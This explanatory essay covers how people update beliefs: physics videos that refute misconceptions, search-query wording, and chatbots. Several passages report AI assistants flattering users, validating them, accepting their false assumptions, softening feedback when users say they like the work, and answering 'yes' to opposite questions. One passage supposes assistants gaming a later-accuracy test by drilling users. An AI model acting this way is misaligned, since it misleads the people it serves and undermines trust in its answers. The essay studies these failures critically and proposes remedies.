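Explaining shows people that they know less than they thought, but it probably doesn't change which side they take or how strongly. This isn't very surprising, since someone who can't say how single-payer health care would work may still want it because she thinks illness shouldn't ruin anyone. Even if people had become more moderate, that wouldn't have proved they were better informed, because some extreme positions are correct. It would be more useful to know whether people who have just failed to explain something go and look it up, which Fernbach and colleagues didn't measure.

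A full explanation may not be necessary. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that people rate their understanding lower when the question is plainly about the mechanism. For the woman with the cold, "What does the antibiotic do to the thing that causes a cold?" is therefore a better question than "Why do you think you need antibiotics?", which she can answer by saying that they worked last time.

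### Teaching that starts with the mistake

People who notice a gap in their knowledge still need to fill it, and a clear explanation may not be enough. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Saying the wrong thing*. They randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to watch one of four videos about Newton's first two laws of motion. The students answered the same 26 questions before and after watching.

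All four videos contained the same correct physics. In one example, a juggler throws a ball upwards. Once it leaves the hand, the only force on it is gravity (ignoring air resistance), but many students believe that a force from the hand stays in the ball and gradually runs out. Two videos never mentioned this idea. In the third, the lecturer described it and explained why it was wrong. In the fourth, an actor playing a student presented it as his own view, and a tutor questioned him until he saw the problem.

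| Video | Length (minutes) | Average gain (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with extra interesting facts | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Lecture that states and refutes the misconceptions | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Conversation between student and tutor | 11:22 | 4.77 |

Length doesn't explain the difference, because the lecture with extra facts was as long as the conversation. The two videos about misconceptions raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations more than the short lecture did. Students who had studied little physics clearly gained. The most advanced students seemed to gain a little too, though that difference could be due to chance, and the misconceptions did them no harm.

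Students found the less effective video clearer. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), students in Muller's interviews called the lecture "clear" and "easy to understand", and the more effective video, a conversation, "confusing". Some said they hadn't needed to pay much attention to the lecture because they already knew how such things worked. Students who watched the conversation reported more mental effort.

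Muller and Sharma's *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* (2007) reports that after a correct lecture, some students said it had presented their own mistaken ideas. For example, a hand has to push a book harder than friction holds it back to start it moving. Students remembered this correctly but wrongly applied it to a book already sliding at a steady speed, when the two forces are equal. Because the audience hears what it expects, an honest teacher can confirm a false belief without saying anything false.

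Muller and Sharma think nothing in the lecture struck these students as new because they were checking it against false ideas, not because they were bad at judging what they knew. Old ideas also get in the way of new ones, even when a student has understood the new ones. Muller had the same trouble after moving from Canada to Australia, where he kept turning on the windscreen wipers when he meant to indicate.

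In a 2006 study, students' confidence in their answers rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale whether or not the video they saw stated misconceptions. But students who saw the misconceptions stated learned about twice as much, so more of their new confidence was justified.

The 2008 results have limits. Muller and colleagues excluded 314 of the 678 students, for reasons such as not finishing the tests or rushing through them. The four remaining groups were about the same size, which makes it less likely that the exclusions favoured one video. Students took the second test straight after the video, so we don't know whether their old ideas returned a month later. Even after watching the conversation, the typical student got ten of the 26 questions wrong.

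Repeating a falsehood, even to correct it, can also make it seem slightly truer. Muller and colleagues mention research in which some readers thought a text supported their ideas when it was meant to refute them, because the refutation wasn't direct enough. A doctor who wants to use the method should therefore say plainly that the idea is wrong and explain why it seemed right. She might tell the woman, "Many people think antibiotics cured their last cold because they felt better a few days after starting them. But colds usually pass in that time anyway, and antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause them."

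### Looking for evidence one didn't choose

People who have no doctor or teacher to ask look things up, and what they find depends partly on what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people wrote a search term for each of six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, like "caffeine health risks". The terms tended to lean slightly towards what people already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm their belief, so most were probably trying to learn something.

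To measure the effect of such wording, Leung and Urminsky told people what to search for on Google. Those who searched for the benefits of caffeine then rated its effect on health at 5.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.43 for those who searched for both benefits and risks, and 3.51 for those who searched for risks. In a follow-up, everyone saw the same results but believed that they came from different searches. Their opinions didn't differ, so the difference in the first study came from the results rather than the search terms. Dutch students who did one of these searches could also take home an energy drink. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the one with caffeine, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

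Chatbots had a similar effect. People who read ChatGPT's answer to "nuclear energy is good" ended up with a better opinion of nuclear energy than those who read its answer to the opposite statement, though the answers acknowledged the other side. (This was GPT-3.5, a very old model by now.)

In a small study of 130 people, searching more didn't help. Those who searched twice stayed as close to their original opinions as those who searched once. A warning helped somewhat. Before giving people a search about the benefits or risks of caffeine, researchers asked some of them to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their minds. This cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

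Broader search results changed people's opinions without any effort from them. In several studies, people typed their own queries into a search engine that secretly added results for a broader term, or showed only those. They ended up with different opinions from people who saw the results they had asked for, and found the results just as useful and relevant. When 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects thinking, half received a direct answer and half a balanced one of about the same length. These two groups also ended up with different opinions and found the answers equally useful and relevant.

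These studies measure whether people change their minds, not whether they end up right. This difference matters little for caffeine, which has both benefits and risks. But antibiotics don't cure colds, and someone who asks whether they do would be worse informed by five pages on each side than by five good pages explaining that they don't. Leung told Biz New Orleans (*Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*) that researchers still need to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

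The wording of a search is only a small part of why beliefs persist. In a study of 751 people, those whose beliefs were one point apart before searching were still 0.64 points apart after using their own search terms, and 0.55 points apart when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

### How to word a question

Wording a question better takes little effort, however. Whether the question is put to a person, a search engine or a chatbot, the answer should not depend on what the person asking already thinks, just as the random triples in the number game didn't depend on the players' guesses. The wordings below are only illustrations.

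| Who or what one asks | Wording that reveals the guess | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague or pharmacist | "I need antibiotics for this cold, don't I?" | "What would you do about a cold like this?" |
| A search engine | "best antibiotic for a cold" | "common cold treatments what works" |
| A chatbot | "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold. Am I right?" | "Which treatments help with a cold, and which don't?" |

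If the answer doesn't mention antibiotics, she can ask about them next. By then she has one opinion that her own can't have influenced.

It is also easy to ask a chatbot the opposite question in a new conversation. Batista and Griffiths observe that a chatbot is likely to say "yes" whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If it says yes to both, its answers give the person no information about film length. Naveed and Fain ran a similar test on 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. The default version of GPT-5.4-mini cleared both people of blame in about a quarter of them.

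People who want feedback on their work are better off not saying whose it is or whether they like it. Naveed and Fain compared the default assistant's feedback on the same arguments, poems and mathematics with and without a remark from the user. When the user said "I really like" the work, the feedback was more positive than without the remark in 95% of the cases where the two differed. The figure was 80% for "I wrote" it and 46%, close to chance, for "I did not write" it.

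Lastly, it helps people to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong. If antibiotics did nothing for colds, the woman would still remember getting better after taking them. But she will ask this, or word any of her questions carefully, only if she already thinks she might be wrong.

### Making assistants less agreeable

Developers can help users who have no such suspicion, most easily by giving the assistant instructions. Naveed and Fain instructed their accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini to stay respectful but keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. This version resisted pressure to change correct answers, and it also became less agreeable in most other respects.

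| How often the assistant… | Default | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| sided with the user's view on questions about language technology (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| validated the user | 78.4% | 50.1% |
| accepted the user's assumptions without question | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| gave more positive feedback after "I really like" the work (50% is neutral) | 94.7% | 65.2% |

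The instructions worked best at stopping the assistant from accepting people's assumptions, which matters for people like the woman with the cold, who takes something mistaken for granted. They hardly stopped it from taking both sides of a quarrel. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged most of these answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Researchers have also tried to change the models themselves. Naveed and Fain list extra training on selected parts of a model, reinforcement learning, and *activation steering*, which alters the model's internal signals while it produces an answer. Such methods could plausibly work without teaching the model new facts. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that traced sycophancy to late stages of a model's processing, where a tendency to favor the user's view overrides facts the model has learned.

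Another remedy is to change what the original training rewards. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 100 people comparing two answers about antibiotics looked up the facts, and the false answer won. If 50 had looked them up, the true answer would have won by about 62 to 38. Fully successful training with the same settings would then multiply the odds of a true answer by more than 100. The true answer starts to win once just over a third of the raters check. Developers can therefore use imperfect raters, as long as enough of them are careful on each kind of question, including those where the false answer feels obvious.

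### The opposite mistake

An assistant can also disagree too much. In an invented example, users dispute an assistant's answer in 100 conversations, and the assistant was right in 60 of them and the user in the other 40. If the assistant always gives in, it ends up right 40 times, and if it never gives in, 60 times. If it weighs what the user says, and so holds firm in 50 of the 60 cases where it was right and changes its answer in 30 of the other 40, it ends up right 80 times. But on a test in which the user is always wrong, an assistant that never gives in would score 100%, and one that weighs what the user says would score only 83%.

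In Naveed and Fain's test of resistance to pressure, the simulated user always argued for a wrong answer or an alternative to the assistant's, so the test can't show whether an assistant that held firm was using good judgement or being obstinate. They point to BASIL, a method published in 2026 that tries to separate sycophantic changes of mind from justified ones.

In the conversations about policy, the accuracy-first assistant may have disagreed with people needlessly. People who talked to it moved about 0.36 points further towards opposing the proposals than people who talked to the default assistant. There is no known right answer on any of the three proposals, one of which was a four-day working week. Perhaps most participants began in favour and the assistant questioned whatever they said, or perhaps it emphasised the objections to these proposals in particular. Either way, it influenced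 people's views, and there is no evidence that it made them better informed.

### Approval or later accuracy

Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate, since users rated the accuracy-first assistant lower on respect and satisfaction. How much ratings fall may depend on how an assistant corrects people. Leung and Urminsky's participants found broad answers as useful as narrow ones, but those answers added information without telling anyone that they were wrong, and the topics were not very sensitive. An assistant could often begin the same way, by telling the woman what is known about colds before it comments on her opinion, though it would still eventually have to tell her that antibiotics don't work on colds.

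A developer could also stop treating satisfaction as the main measure of success and test what users know later. Some time after a conversation about colds, a sample of users who had agreed to it would answer a few questions without help and say how sure they were. The confidence of Muller's students rose equally after all four videos, so a developer who relied on confidence would have thought the videos equally good, but the test showed that two of them taught about twice as much as the others.

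The developer of a widely used chatbot could easily find enough people to compare two versions. If users of one version were right about a question 60% of the time and users of the other 65%, the developer would need about 1,500 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Choosing the questions is harder. If people were asked only whether antibiotics cure colds, an assistant could do well by telling everyone something false, such as that antibiotics only work in warm weather. The test should therefore include cases that the conversation didn't cover, such as flu or a bacterial infection. If developers trained assistants on the results, the questions would also have to change often, or the assistants might learn to drill people on the expected answers.

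Many conversations, such as those about a quarrel with a sister or whether to ban single-use plastics, have no known correct answer to check a response against. For some of these, developers could ask users to rate the advice again after events have shown whether it was good. A user who loved hearing that her business plan was brilliant may think differently a year later. Using later ratings resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that news firms slant less when readers are likely to learn the truth. But many users won't reply a year later, and those who do may not be typical.

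Later accuracy can't completely replace satisfaction as a measure, because people also use assistants for comfort and routine work, and they will abandon one that constantly irritates them, however accurate it is. A developer could require a new version to leave users at least as well informed as the old one did, then use satisfaction to choose among the versions that pass.
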